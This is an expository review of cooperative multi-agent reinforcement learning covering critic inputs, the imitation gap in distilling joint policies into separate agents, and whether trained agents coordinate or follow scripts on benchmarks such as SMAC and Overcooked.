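Omitting the agents' histories from the critic's input can do more harm than omitting the state. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that a critic that receives only the state can bias learning, especially in tasks where agents need to gather information.

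Take the two-door tiger problem, and suppose both agents listen twice and then open the door that their own evidence favours, choosing at random if the two sounds conflict. Listening together costs 2. It doesn't move the tiger, so the state is the same before and after, and so is the critic's estimate $V(s)$. Ignoring discounting, the one-step advantage of listening is

$$-2 + V(s) - V(s) = -2$$

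whatever the agents hear. Training on this advantage discourages listening every time, although listening is what lets the agents find the right door.

A critic that receives the joint history can tell when the evidence is good. For this pair of policies, listening together has these values:

| What the agents have heard | Critic with the joint history | Critic with only the state |
|---|---|---|
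| Nothing yet | −16.2 | −18.2 |
| One sound each, from the same side | −1.0 | −18.2 |
| One sound each, from opposite sides | −52.7 | −18.2 |

Lyu and colleagues work out the first row, and the other two follow from the same rewards and probabilities. The state-only critic's estimate is too low even at the start, because the state doesn't show how often the agents have already listened. They listen on two of every three steps, so the estimate includes an average of three rounds of listening from any point, instead of the actual two. Those three rounds bring a total reward of −6, and opening the doors then brings −12.2 on average.

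A state's value averages over every history that leads to that state, however much the agents have found out by then. The proof by Lyu and colleagues uses two joint histories that give each state the same probability but lead the agents to act differently afterwards. The true values of the two histories can then differ, even though the average of the state values is the same for both.

The size of the problem depends on how the algorithm uses the critic. A critic used only as a baseline, like MAPPO's at $\lambda = 1$, can't bias the expected gradient, so listening gets credit for the good openings that follow it. MAPPO usually runs close to this setting, which limits the bias.

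The repair is to give the critic both the history and the state. Suppose that each agent has heard one sound from the left. Such a critic values listening again at about 1.0 if the tiger really is on the left and at −63.8 if it is on the right. Given what the agents have heard, these cases have probabilities of 97% and 3%, so the average is −1.0, exactly the value that the joint history alone would give. In general,

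$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid \mathbf{h}}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})\big]$$

and the expected gradient is correct again. Lyu and colleagues prove that, with converged critics, this gradient is at least as noisy as the one from a joint-history critic. They still recommend the combination as the default for an unfamiliar task, because the state makes values easier to learn.

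Their experimental results are broadly consistent with this. Over 20 runs per method, critics with both inputs did best in the tiger problem, in a box-pushing task and in a maze that agents have to clean. But in most SMAC battles, where agents were trained with COMA, the state-only critic did best. Lyu and colleagues explain that the bias disappears if the policies are reactive and each state always produces the same observations, since the agents then respond to a given state in the same way however they reached it. SMAC nearly meets these conditions, because a unit's observation is the state with distant units removed, and distant units rarely affect what it should do.

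The state-only critic's bias can even help by accident. In the task with two targets for the box, agents trained with history-based critics settled for the nearby target, while those trained with the state-only critic reached the distant one.

### What a policy network has reason to keep

An unbiased critic makes the policy's expected updates correct, but this doesn't tell us what the policy network represents. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in single agents. They trained PPO on Procgen, a set of video games with many generated levels, and compared an actor and critic that shared their early layers with a pair that had separate networks. Using mutual information, they measured how much the internal features revealed about various facts. Separating the networks changed these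 amounts as follows:

| Fact | Actor's features | Critic's features |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| How much reward is still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one moment to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The last row shows the largest difference. Garcin and colleagues explain it with the example of an assembly line where an agent accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. An ideal actor needs only two internal states, "accept" and "reject", and neither contains information about what comes next. A critic has to estimate future reward, so it benefits from information such as how many parts are left.

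If the same holds in teams, training encourages a MAPPO actor with its own network to remember a hidden fact only when that fact would change its action. For example, a stalker that should retreat regardless of where the zealot went does not need to remember the zealot's position. A QMIX agent's network estimates values, so training also gives it some encouragement to track facts that affect the return but not its action. But the mixer's offset can account for many of those facts during training, so the agent may not need to track them. These are conjectures, since the experiments involved no teams.

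### Training an agent to predict the state

One could also train the network to represent the state directly. The usual way to do this is an *auxiliary loss*, a second objective added to the main one. The agent's network gets an extra output that predicts the global state from the local history, and the training program, which knows the true state, minimises

$$L = L_{\text{main}} - \beta \log p_\theta(s \mid h_i)$$

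where $\beta$ sets how much the prediction matters. After training, the extra output can go, while the internal features that supported it stay in the network. Kraemer and Banerjee's robots learned a related prediction, of the state and the other robot's action, and used it to compute their values.

The average prediction loss is lowest when $p_\theta(s \mid h_i)$ equals the true probability $P(s \mid h_i)$. In the left-right game, a perfectly trained agent 2 would therefore predict "left" with 70% confidence after a left signal. Training with the correct answer can't raise that figure, because the agent's input doesn't include the answer.

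It is also unclear whether predicting the state helps an agent act. Garcin and colleagues found that auxiliary objectives helped the actor when they favoured features that hold across levels, and tended to do badly when they conflicted with the actor's own specialisation. A full global state contains many details that an actor would otherwise discard, so predicting only the hidden facts relevant to its choices might work better.

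A related method, phasic policy gradient, periodically trains the actor's network to predict returns while penalising changes to its action probabilities. Garcin and colleagues report that some studies found that adding value information to the actor improved generalisation, while others found that agents with less accurate value predictions generalised better.

### What no agent could infer

The probability $P(s \mid h_i)$ of state $s$ given the agent's history $h_i$ is the limit of what an agent can know about the hidden state. The agent doesn't need to observe facts that never vary. If the enemy always starts in the same place, for example, the weights can store it. Other facts leave traces in the agent's history, which the network may or may not learn to use. For anything else, the agent can learn only how often each possibility occurs.

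Hong and colleagues tested how far agents can get with very little information, by setting every unit's sight range in SMAC to zero. Each unit then knew only its own attributes and which actions it could take. (The list of actions still gives something away, since a unit can attack an enemy only if that enemy is within range.) They trained QMIX in the ordinary way, and also had zero-sight agents imitate a QMIX team that saw the whole state. The first column below gives the win rates, in percent, that Yu and colleagues found for QMIX with normal sight:

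| Map | QMIX, normal sight | QMIX, zero sight | Imitation, zero sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 97.7 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| 3s5z | 88.3 | 90.2 | 93.3 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 92.2 | 33.9 | 70.8 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 75.8 | 36.4 | 50.6 |
| MMM2 | 87.5 | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 98.4 | 1.9 | 43.9 |

The first column comes from a different program and training set-up, so small differences between it and the other columns mean little. On the first two maps, agents without sight win about as often as agents with it, so winning those battles evidently takes very little knowledge of where anyone else is.

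The last row is three stalkers against five zealots, where QMIX's win rate falls from 98.4% to 1.9%. The difficulty of kiting zealots the stalkers can't see explains at most part of this drop, because the imitating agents had the same observations as the zero-sight QMIX agents and won 43.9% of their games. At least 42 points of the drop therefore came from how QMIX learned, not from what the stalkers could know. The other 54 or so may reflect facts that no stalker could infer without sight, or inferences that imitation also failed to teach.

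## Can a joint plan be compiled into separate policies on purpose?

Some methods first learn a policy for the whole team, using everyone's observations, and then turn it into separate policies. Most do this by *distillation*, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's outputs. The teacher is a joint plan that could run as it is if the agents could pool their observations, so the difference between its score and the students' score measures how much performance is lost by compiling it.

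### The imitation gap

A student that copies a teacher with a better view learns the average of the teacher's behaviour over everything the student can't see. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between the two policies the *imitation gap*. If $s$ is the state and $o$ is what the student observes, they show that standard imitation training leads to

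$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid o) = \sum_s P(s \mid o)\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s)$$

This is marginalising again, but over the teacher's actions instead of their values.

A small version of one of their examples has three doors and two states. Door 1 opens with a fixed code and hides a reward of 1. Doors 2 and 3 open freely. One hides a reward of 2 and the other a penalty of 2, and which is which changes at random between episodes. The teacher knows the state and always opens the door with the reward of 2. The student can't tell the two states apart, so it learns to open doors 2 and 3 equally often and earns 0 on average. Entering the code would earn 1 every time, but the teacher never does that. If the penalty were 10, the teacher would behave the same way and the student would average −4.

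In the left-right game, a teacher that sees the correct side sends both agents there and earns 10. Agent 1 can copy this perfectly. After a left signal, the teacher sends agent 2 left 70% of the time, so agent 2's copied policy goes left with probability 0.7. It reaches the correct side in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of games, and the team earns 5.8. Following the signal instead would earn 7, and the script "always left" would earn 8.

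Copying a joint policy into separate policies can fail even when every agent sees everything. *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) gives an example in which three agents each pick a number and succeed if the numbers add up to 10. A joint policy can have them choose in turn, with agent 1 picking 3 or 4 at random, agent 2 picking 3, and agent 3 picking the number that brings the total to 10. But if agents 1 and 3 copy their parts separately, each picks 3 or 4 at random, and the total is 10 only half the time. A joint policy that always chose 4, 3 and 3 would work equally well, and the agents could copy it separately without loss.

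### Copying values instead of actions

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *CTDS*, train a centralised teacher with decentralised students. The teacher is a VDN, QMIX or QPLEX team whose agents have unlimited sight. Each student has a network of the same design but only the normal view, and learns to match the teacher's value for every action:

$$L = \sum_i \sum_a \big(\hat{Q}_i(\hat{h}_i, a) - Q_i(h_i, a)\big)^2$$

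The hats mark the teacher's values and histories. After training, only the students remain.

Copying values avoids some of the problems with copying actions. In the door example, the teacher's values for doors 2 and 3 each average 0, while door 1 is worth 1 in both states, so the student enters the code. In the left-right game, agent 2 would learn a value of 7 for following its signal and 3 for going against it, and the team would earn 7. The team would still miss the script worth 8, because the teacher's values assume that agent 1 goes to the correct side.

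Zhao and colleagues prove that a student trained on a fixed teacher approaches the teacher's expected value over the hidden information. They assume that this information is independent of what the student sees, which is rarely true. The assumption is unnecessary, because minimising squared error gives the correct average for each student history without it.

However, the theorem doesn't show that acting on this average is wise, because the teacher's values assume that the teacher will still see everything one step later. In the two-door tiger problem, a teacher that sees the tiger expects a reward of 20 from opening the correct door, so it values listening first at 18. If the agents could also wait for free, the teacher would value waiting at 20. Its students would copy both values and wait forever, although only listening would tell them where the tiger is.

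Zhao and colleagues tested the method in SMAC with the agents' sight range cut to 2. These are the average win rates, in percent, over five runs with QMIX:

| Map | Ordinary QMIX | Teacher | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 21.2 | 66.9 | 48.1 |
| 9m_vs_11m | 6.9 | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 8.8 | 58.8 | 42.5 |
| MMM2 | 20.6 | 80.6 | 28.1 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 69.4 | 82.5 | 80.6 |
| Average | 25.4 | 59.6 | 42.1 |

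The students lost 17.5 points on average, but the loss ranged from almost nothing on 2c_vs_64zg to 52.5 points on MMM2. They still won more often than ordinary QMIX agents with the same view. Some of the loss was probably unavoidable, because no policy with a sight range of 2 can use everything the teacher saw. Some may have come from training on data the teacher collected. A student that makes a mistake can end up in a situation the teacher would have avoided, which the student never learned to handle.

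Other methods distil more than values. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Distillation* (Tseng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trains a teacher on recorded games as if a single agent had played them, then distils its internal features, and the relations between different agents' features, into the students. *PTDE* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2024) distils a summary of the global information relevant to each agent and reports little loss of performance in execution.

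### Taking the messages away

The agents in Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), *CADP*, share information during most of training and then learn to do without it. Each agent $j$ turns its observation into a message $v_j$, and agent $i$ receives a weighted average of all the messages, including its own:

$$z_i = \sum_j c_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \sum_j c_{ij} = 1$$

The agent's recurrent network takes in $z_i$ together with the agent's own observation. About three quarters of the way through training, the program adds a *pruning loss*, which simplifies to

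$$L_p = -\sum_i \log c_{ii}$$

This pushes each agent's weight on its own message towards 1. Once the weight reaches 1, the teammates' messages have no effect and can be removed. The same network is used throughout, so no student has to copy a teacher. Training on the team reward continues as the messages lose influence, so the agents can find new ways to coordinate.

Zhou and colleagues don't prove that pruning preserves the team's return. In their experiments, agents cut off from messages won almost no games before pruning, but after it they did nearly as well as agents that still received messages. On the map 3s5z_vs_3s6z, adding CADP raised QMIX's win rate from 24% to 93% and MAPPO's from 35% to 90%. Some of this gain may come from faster learning, since Yu and colleagues got 84.4% from ordinary MAPPO on the same map, with a different set-up and game version.

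The small final difference between the joint and separate versions doesn't prove that compilation causes no loss in performance. *Is Centralized Training with Decentralized Execution Framework Centralized Enough for MARL?* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, explains that pruning lets the joint model adjust to what the separate agents can do. If that adjustment made the joint model worse, the difference between the two versions would still be small.

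CADP also beat QMIX in a football simulator where each player's own observation contains as much information as the global state, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on hidden information. The messages there couldn't add any information about the state, so they must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the network easier to train.

Agents that have learned to communicate do badly when their communication is simply cut off. Zhou and colleagues cut it off in four methods designed to reduce communication, and most of the resulting win rates were no better than those of ordinary QMIX. One of them, MAIC, won 1% of games on the corridor map, where QMIX won 70%.

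### Building the joint policy out of separate ones

*AgentMixer* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives another example of a plan that agents can't copy. Two robots whose sizes change between episodes have to reach opposite ends of a bridge with two passages. Each passage has room for two small robots or one big one. A controller that sees both sizes sends two small robots through the shorter passage together. But a robot can't see the other's size, so robots that copy this controller sometimes jam the shorter passage. They would do better to agree on different passages and always use those.

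In AgentMixer, an extra network called the policy modifier takes in the separate policies and the global state, and outputs adjusted policies that together form the joint policy. The joint policy chooses the actions in the training episodes and is trained on the reward. For separate agents to be able to use the joint policy, its most likely joint action must be the combination of their own most likely actions. For continuous actions, the joint policy therefore takes its means from the separate policies, and the modifier controls only how widely the actions vary around them. This lets the global state change how the team explores without changing its most likely joint action.

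For discrete actions, the modifier adds learned offsets to the logarithms of the action probabilities. The formula allows a large offset to change which action is most likely, so the constraint is not guaranteed to hold.

Li, Zhao and colleagues prove two main results:

- If separate policies can reproduce the best joint policy exactly, repeated distillation finds them. The proof assumes networks that can represent any policy needed and exact training updates.
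- AgentMixer's separate policies form an *$\epsilon$-approximate correlated equilibrium*, which here means that no agent can raise the return by more than $\epsilon$ by swapping its chosen actions for others.

The equilibrium result is very weak because the proof defines $\epsilon$ as the difference between the best joint policy's return and the return that training reached, so $\epsilon$ is large if training goes badly. The proof also treats the joint and separate policies as identical once their most likely actions agree, although they can still assign different probabilities to other actions.

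In one of AgentMixer's experiments, each leg of a simulated four-legged robot is an agent that observes only itself. Plain imitation of a controller with full information did well in training but poorly in execution, while AgentMixer's separate policies performed similarly to its joint policy. AgentMixer also reached the payoff of 11 in the Climb game, while MAPPO reached a lower one. In SMACv2, AgentMixer won 47% to 71% of games, compared with 29% to 51% for MAPPO, but those games hardly test the imitation gap, since MAPPO agents that saw the full state in execution did about as well as agents that didn't.

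### A guide that stays close to the learners

MAGPO, the method of Li, Xie and Lu, trains a joint policy called the guide, in which agents choose in turn and each takes the earlier choices into account. Alongside it are the learners, the separate policies that the team will use in execution. In theory, each round has four steps:

1. The guide plays and collects data.
2. The guide improves on the reward.
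3. The learners move as close to the improved guide as separate policies can.
4. The guide resets to match the learners.

Write $\pi_k$ for the learners' joint policy in round $k$ and $\hat{\mu}$ for the improved guide. The second and third steps are

$$\hat{\mu}(\mathbf{a} \mid s) \propto \pi_k(\mathbf{a} \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q(s, \mathbf{a})}, \qquad \pi_{k+1} = \arg\min_\pi D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \hat{\mu})$$

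where $\eta$ is the step size and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Substituting the guide into the learners' objective shows that the learners maximise

$$\eta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Q] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)$$

Keeping the old policies is always possible and makes the penalty zero, so the new policies must have at least as high an expected value. Li, Xie and Lu conclude that the team's return never falls from one round to the next. The proof assumes exact updates, a separate table entry for every state, and agents that all see the full state.

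Learning can get stuck below the best return even if the return never falls. Suppose both agents in the Climb game start by choosing at random. With $\eta = 1$, the guide puts 97% of its probability on (A, A), and the closest separate policies nearly always choose A, for a payoff close to 11. With $\eta = 0.1$, (A, A) is still the guide's most likely joint action, at 26%, but the closest separate policies favour C. Here, the large step takes the learners straight to the best joint action, while the small step follows the same gradient as ordinary policy gradient methods.

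In practice, MAGPO keeps the ratio of the guide's action probabilities to a learner's between $1/\delta$ and $\delta$, for some $\delta$ above 1, and also trains the learners directly on the reward. The guide receives all the agents' observations, so the theorem no longer applies. The best $\delta$ depends on the task. A $\delta$ close to 1 helped in a number game based on the sum-to-10 example, but hindered learning in a robot warehouse where the learners could copy the guide more easily.

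Li, Xie and Lu compared methods on 43 tasks, with ten runs each. Their joint policy is a network called Sable, which serves both as MAGPO's guide and as the teacher in a version of CTDS that copies action probabilities. A selection of the scores:

| Task | Joint policy alone | CTDS | MAGPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, tiny-4ag | 43.6 | 14.4 | 31.0 | 26.3 |
| Warehouse, medium-4ag | 12.7 | 8.2 | 11.5 | 7.8 |
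| MPE, spread_5ag | −12.8 | −20.4 | −18.7 | −22.8 |
| SMAX, 10m_vs_11m | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Number game, 3 agents, targets up to 30 | 153.7 | 112.0 | 153.1 | 156.4 |
| Number game, 5 agents, targets up to 80 | 48.4 | 19.6 | 157.6 | 142.5 |

On tiny-4ag, the CTDS students kept a third of the joint policy's score, and MAGPO's learners kept 71%. MAPPO, which had no joint policy to copy, reached 60% of that score, so plain distillation did worse than training without a teacher. In the larger number game, MAGPO scored far higher than Sable did alone, which suggests that keeping a joint policy close to separate policies can also make it easier to learn. MAGPO beat CTDS and both CTDE baselines, MAPPO and HAPPO, on 32 of the 43 tasks.

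Li, Xie and Lu designed the number game to expose the weakness of CTDS, and the CTDS students did score well below MAGPO and MAPPO. The sum-to-10 example also includes a warning that agents under ordinary CTDE might all correct the same error at once and overshoot. But in the number game, MAPPO did about as well as MAGPO with three agents and not much worse with five. Agents can settle on who picks which number through ordinary training, as they did in the permutation game.

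### Restricting what the teacher can use

The same problem with hidden information arises for single agents, but they have no teammates whose choices must match. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) restricts the teacher during its own training. One network encodes the teacher's observation and another encodes the student's, and both learn to produce the same code for the same moment. The teacher chooses its actions from this code alone. During execution, the student uses the same policy with its own encoder.

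The imitation gap is zero if the teacher's action depends only on what the student observes. Mammadov and colleagues don't prove that RAIL achieves this, but their results come close. In one task, an agent has to find which of a grid's four corners is the target, and only the teacher can see the answer. An ordinary teacher always succeeded, but a student that copied it succeeded 24% of the time. With RAIL, both always succeeded. A probe trained on the RAIL teacher's code predicted the target corner 25.4% of the time, about as often as guessing, so the teacher had to search for the corner as the student would.

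When the teacher's reward was allowed to change the encoders, the student's success rate fell back to 28%. The teacher evidently returns to using private information whenever training allows it. A student trained directly on the reward, with no teacher, also solved the corner task every time, so RAIL's main advantage was in harder tasks. In one task with camera images, RAIL reached 98%, compared with 78% for direct training.

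For a team, a restriction like RAIL's would have to apply to each agent's view separately. Even then, it would not stop a joint policy from linking the agents' random choices, as in the sum-to-10 example. MAGPO's constraint addresses both problems, though only approximately.

### Ordinary CTDE has no joint plan to copy

VDN, QMIX and MAPPO search among separate policies from the start, so they never produce a joint plan that could run by itself and that the agents then have to copy. QMIX does learn values for joint actions, but its best joint action always combines the actions that the agents individually value most, so a controller using the mixer would make the same choices as the agents. MAPPO's critic estimates expected return and can't choose actions.

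Their policies can still count as compiled joint plans, like the policy trees of an offline planner. Neither approach has an imitation gap, because both consider only policies the agents can execute.

Searching for separate policies directly is harder, as in the Climb game. Learning a joint policy first can avoid this difficulty, but only if separate agents can follow the plan it finds. CADP, AgentMixer and MAGPO all enforce this condition during training, which moves them back towards ordinary CTDE. In the theoretical version of MAGPO, the joint guide policy starts every round as an exact copy of the separate policies.

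## Do trained agents respond to one another or follow a script?

Trained agents can often win by following a script. In many of the battles used to test QMIX and MAPPO, they need little more information than which unit they control and how much time has passed. Scripts fail when starting positions vary or teammates behave unpredictably, and in those settings the same learning algorithms can produce agents that use their observations.

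### Winning StarCraft battles by the clock

In an environment with no randomness, a deterministic joint policy produces the same episode every time, so each agent could replay a fixed list of actions without observing anything. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues used this fact to find out how much randomness the original SMAC battles contain. They trained agents whose only inputs were their identity and the time step, and compared them with agents that also received the usual observations. The algorithms still had access to the global state during training.

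With MAPPO, the scripted agents won as often as agents that could see on the maps 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m they won less often, but still often. On corridor and 2c_vs_64zg they learned nothing. Ellis and colleagues then tried QMIX on the maps that MAPPO's scripts had not completely solved, and its scripts did well on 2c_vs_64zg and MMM2. Scripts from both algorithms failed on only four maps: 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

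These battles reward tactics that look like teamwork, such as focusing fire, where several units shoot one enemy until it dies and then turn to the next. A scripted team can do this because training has coordinated the agents' lists of actions in advance. For example, three marines can all shoot enemy 4 at step 12 without checking what the others are doing.

The scripted agents still had some information about enemies, because they kept SMAC's list of available actions, which reveals whether an enemy is in range. An agent with the fixed ranking "attack enemy 1, otherwise attack enemy 2, otherwise advance" would react to where the enemies are, even though its network receives no observation of them. Some of the scripts' success may depend on this information.

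Ellis and colleagues tested how much trained QMIX teams use their observations. They hid every feature of the observations and the state, then trained a new network to reproduce the team values from what was left, which was essentially the time step. On the maps they plotted, the typical error peaked at about 15% of the average value and stayed between 5% and 10% for most of the episode. They concluded that the observations contribute little to the values.

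This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a team could win every battle at about the same pace by reacting skilfully to small differences. The reward still to come would then fall steadily during each battle, so elapsed time would predict it well even though the agents could not win without their observations. The test shows that episodes on these maps unfold in much the same way, but it doesn't show that the agents ignore their observations.

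### Randomising the battles

The revised benchmark randomises unit types and starting positions. In some battles the two sides start as mirror images of each other, and in others the enemies surround the team from four directions. Units also have their true sight and attack ranges from the game, with a minimum attack range of 2, whereas SMAC gave every unit type the same ranges.

Scripts based on MAPPO failed on every map of the new benchmark, including those where agents that received observations did well. In the value-prediction test, hiding all the features raised the error by at least 12% of the average value on the new maps, compared with at most 7% on the old ones. QMIX and MAPPO won roughly half their battles when the sides were equal, and very few when 20 units faced 23. MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically, so the centralised critic seems to have added little here.

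Random starts force each agent to respond to its surroundings, but it may still need nothing from its teammates. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability *meaningful* only if one agent observes something that matters to a teammate's choice and that the teammate can't see or infer from its own observation.

They built a harder version of the benchmark to create this situation. The first agent to spot an enemy can see it normally from then on, but each teammate has only a probability $p$ of ever seeing it. They also removed the list of available actions, because it would reveal the enemy's presence. Six agents fight five enemies. At $p = 1$, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of the maps. At $p = 0$, they struggled to reach even modest win rates, and they did hardly better at $p = 0.5$.

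A marine that can't see a zealot might still learn something from a teammate that suddenly backs away. The agents apparently made little use of such clues, but the size of the gap doesn't show how much of the missing information they could have recovered. MAPPO had the larger of the two gaps.

### The Prediction Game

In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera and colleagues designed a game that seems to require agents to model each other. At every step, each agent chooses an action and predicts every other agent's action. The team's reward is the accuracy of these predictions. Each agent observes its two immediate neighbours' actions from the previous step.

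Four agents learned together with IPPO. Some teams had recurrent networks, while others had networks without memory. Blind versions of both received no observations, no record of their own past actions and no time step. The middle column gives the average scores over ten training runs:

| Agents | With the teammates they trained with | With two teammates replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, seeing | 9.97 | 4.80 |
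| No memory, seeing | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| No memory, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did nearly as well as the others because the agents choose the actions that they have to predict, and agents that always play the same action are easy to predict. A blind agent without memory has no other way to succeed, since its network gets the same empty input at every step and must output the same probabilities. A blind recurrent agent can also use its internal state as a clock, because that state can still change from step to step. The seeing agents seem to have settled on similar habits, since their observations and internal states had little mutual information with their actions.

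Tessera and colleagues then replaced two of the four agents with programs that cycle through the actions. If there are $A$ actions, program $i$ plays

$$a_i(t) = \left(i + \left\lfloor \frac{t}{k_i} \right\rfloor + \phi_i\right) \bmod A$$

so it repeats each action for $k_i$ steps and then moves on to the next. The offset $\phi_i$ changes at random from episode to episode. With four actions, $k = 3$ and an offset of 1, program 0 plays 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0.

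Scores fell to between 4 and 5, about what guessing would give. If each remaining learner still predicts the other correctly and guesses among four actions for each of the two newcomers, it gets $(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14)/3$, or half, of its predictions right. So the two original teammates may well have kept their convention and lost points on the newcomers.

The comparison between seeing and blind agents is more informative than the drop itself. A newcomer with $k = 3$ repeats its last action two times out of three, so its next action is fairly predictable, and every learner could see at least one newcomer. Yet the seeing agents scored no better than the blind ones, which is strong evidence that they weren't using their view of their neighbours in any helpful way.

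### Teammates with a rhythm of their own

The same networks did learn to use observations of their teammates when they were trained from the start alongside two cycling programs. Recurrent agents learned to predict the cycles well, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The mutual information between observations, internal states and actions rose considerably.

Memory helps because an agent without it can see that its neighbour just played 2, but not whether this was the first 2 or the third. A recurrent agent can count, and it uses the count to predict what its teammate will do next. It therefore has a teammate model, but a modest one, because the programs it predicts never respond to anyone. The game also rewards predictions directly, whereas in most tasks a prediction is useful only if it leads to a better action.

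None of these agents had a centralised critic or shared any weights. They shared only episodes and a reward, which was enough for them to form a convention, as the gradient argument of Peshkin and colleagues would suggest. Strictly speaking, this is decentralised training, not CTDE. Tessera and colleagues left MAPPO to later work, so the experiment doesn't show directly what a centralised critic would have changed. The difference may have been small, since a centralised critic's extra information averages out of the expected policy update.

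The same paper found that blind agents without a clock can earn substantial returns in some MaBrax tasks. Agents can apparently produce part of a walking motion without sensing the rest of the robot's body.

### Six measures for 37 scenarios

The earlier comparison between MAPPO and IPPO on 32 tasks comes from *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, in which Tessera and colleagues also looked for signs of memory and mutual influence. They trained both algorithms with and without memory across 37 scenarios, but used only IPPO in the original Overcooked, where both cooks see everything.

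Most of their measures are forms of *conditional mutual information*, $I(X;Y \mid Z)$, which is how much $X$ helps predict $Y$ when $Z$ is already known. In the table, $O_i$ and $A_i$ are agent $i$'s current observation and action, $\tau_i$ is its history up to the previous step, $M_i$ is its memory and $J$ is the average return. For agents without memory, a short window of past observations replaces $M_i$.

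| Measure | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Memory gap | $J_{\text{recurrent}} - J_{\text{reactive}}$ | How much return memory adds |
| Observation–action relevance | $I(O_i; A_i)$ | How well an agent's current observation predicts its action |
| History–action relevance | $I(M_i; A_i \mid O_i)$ | How much its memory adds to that prediction |
| Private information flow | $I(\tau_i, O_i; A_j \mid \tau_j, O_j)$ | How much agent $i$'s history and observation add to agent $j$'s own in predicting $j$'s action |
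| Action–action coupling | $I(A_i; A_j \mid O_i, O_j)$ | How much one agent's action reveals about another's at the same step, beyond what they both currently observe |
| Directed action information | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(\tau_i; A_j \mid \tau_j)$ | How much agent $i$'s past adds to agent $j$'s past in predicting $j$'s next action, averaged over an episode of $T$ steps |

Tessera and colleagues divide each information measure by the uncertainty about the action being explained. A coupling of 0.1 means that one agent's action removes 10% of the remaining uncertainty about the other's.

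Estimates from limited data can come out positive even when there is no real dependence. As a baseline, the researchers therefore shuffled each agent's actions within each episode and recalculated the measures. They counted a property as present if the original estimate was above the average for the shuffled data. For memory to count as useful, recurrent agents also had to earn significantly higher returns. These are the numbers of scenarios that passed:

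| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory raises returns | Private information flow | Same-step coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original SMAC maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi, two players | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
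| All | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

OvercookedV2 is a revision of Overcooked that hides some information from the cooks. Tessera and colleagues conclude that agents can often succeed on popular benchmarks without reasoning from their histories about hidden states and teammates.

Memory helped in 16 of the 37 scenarios, but that total depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. The two versions of Overcooked account for 16 of the 37, and memory helped in none of those. It helped in 16 of the remaining 21.

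Where memory helped, it may have done so by letting agents keep time. On the original SMAC maps, a script that follows the clock can win many battles. An agent with neither memory nor a clock can't follow such a script, but a recurrent agent can, because it can count steps. If the same is true of the SMAX maps that imitate them, part of the advantage of memory there could come from running better scripts rather than from remembering enemies or watching teammates.

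### Three tasks with different information

Tessera and colleagues used MPE to study how the structure of the observations affects coordination. They trained MAPPO agents on three tasks.

In Simple Reference, two agents must each reach a landmark known only to the other, and they can exchange messages through a wide channel. The goal information is available at every step. History–action relevance was lowest in this task, at about 0.06, and the two measures of what passes between agents were also low.

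In Speaker–Listener, one agent sees the goal but can't move, and the other can move but doesn't know the goal. A narrow message channel connects them. Directed action information was highest in this task, at more than 0.15.

In Simple Spread, agents have to cover different landmarks without exchanging messages. History–action relevance and private information flow were highest in this task, and directed action information was about 0.12. Tessera and colleagues infer that the agents used each other's movements to avoid heading for the same landmark.

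They conclude that bottlenecks in the available information largely determine what form coordination takes. The results fit this account, but the tasks also differ in other ways, such as what the agents have to do and whether they all move, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bottlenecks.

In Speaker–Listener, the listener gets information about the goal only from the speaker's messages, so a listener that reliably reaches the right landmark must be responding to them. The meaning of those messages is still a convention, because training could have settled on any assignment of signals to landmarks. Once settled, the assignment stays fixed in both agents' weights. Agents can therefore rely on a convention and respond to one another at the same time.

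### Conventions that leave no trace

These measures can't detect a convention in which agents never vary their actions. When both agents in the left-right game always go left, they coordinate perfectly, but every information measure is zero, and normalising it would mean dividing zero by zero. Several MaBrax entries in the audit are similarly undefined because the agents' actions varied too little. A low score may therefore mean either that agents don't coordinate or that they follow a fixed convention.

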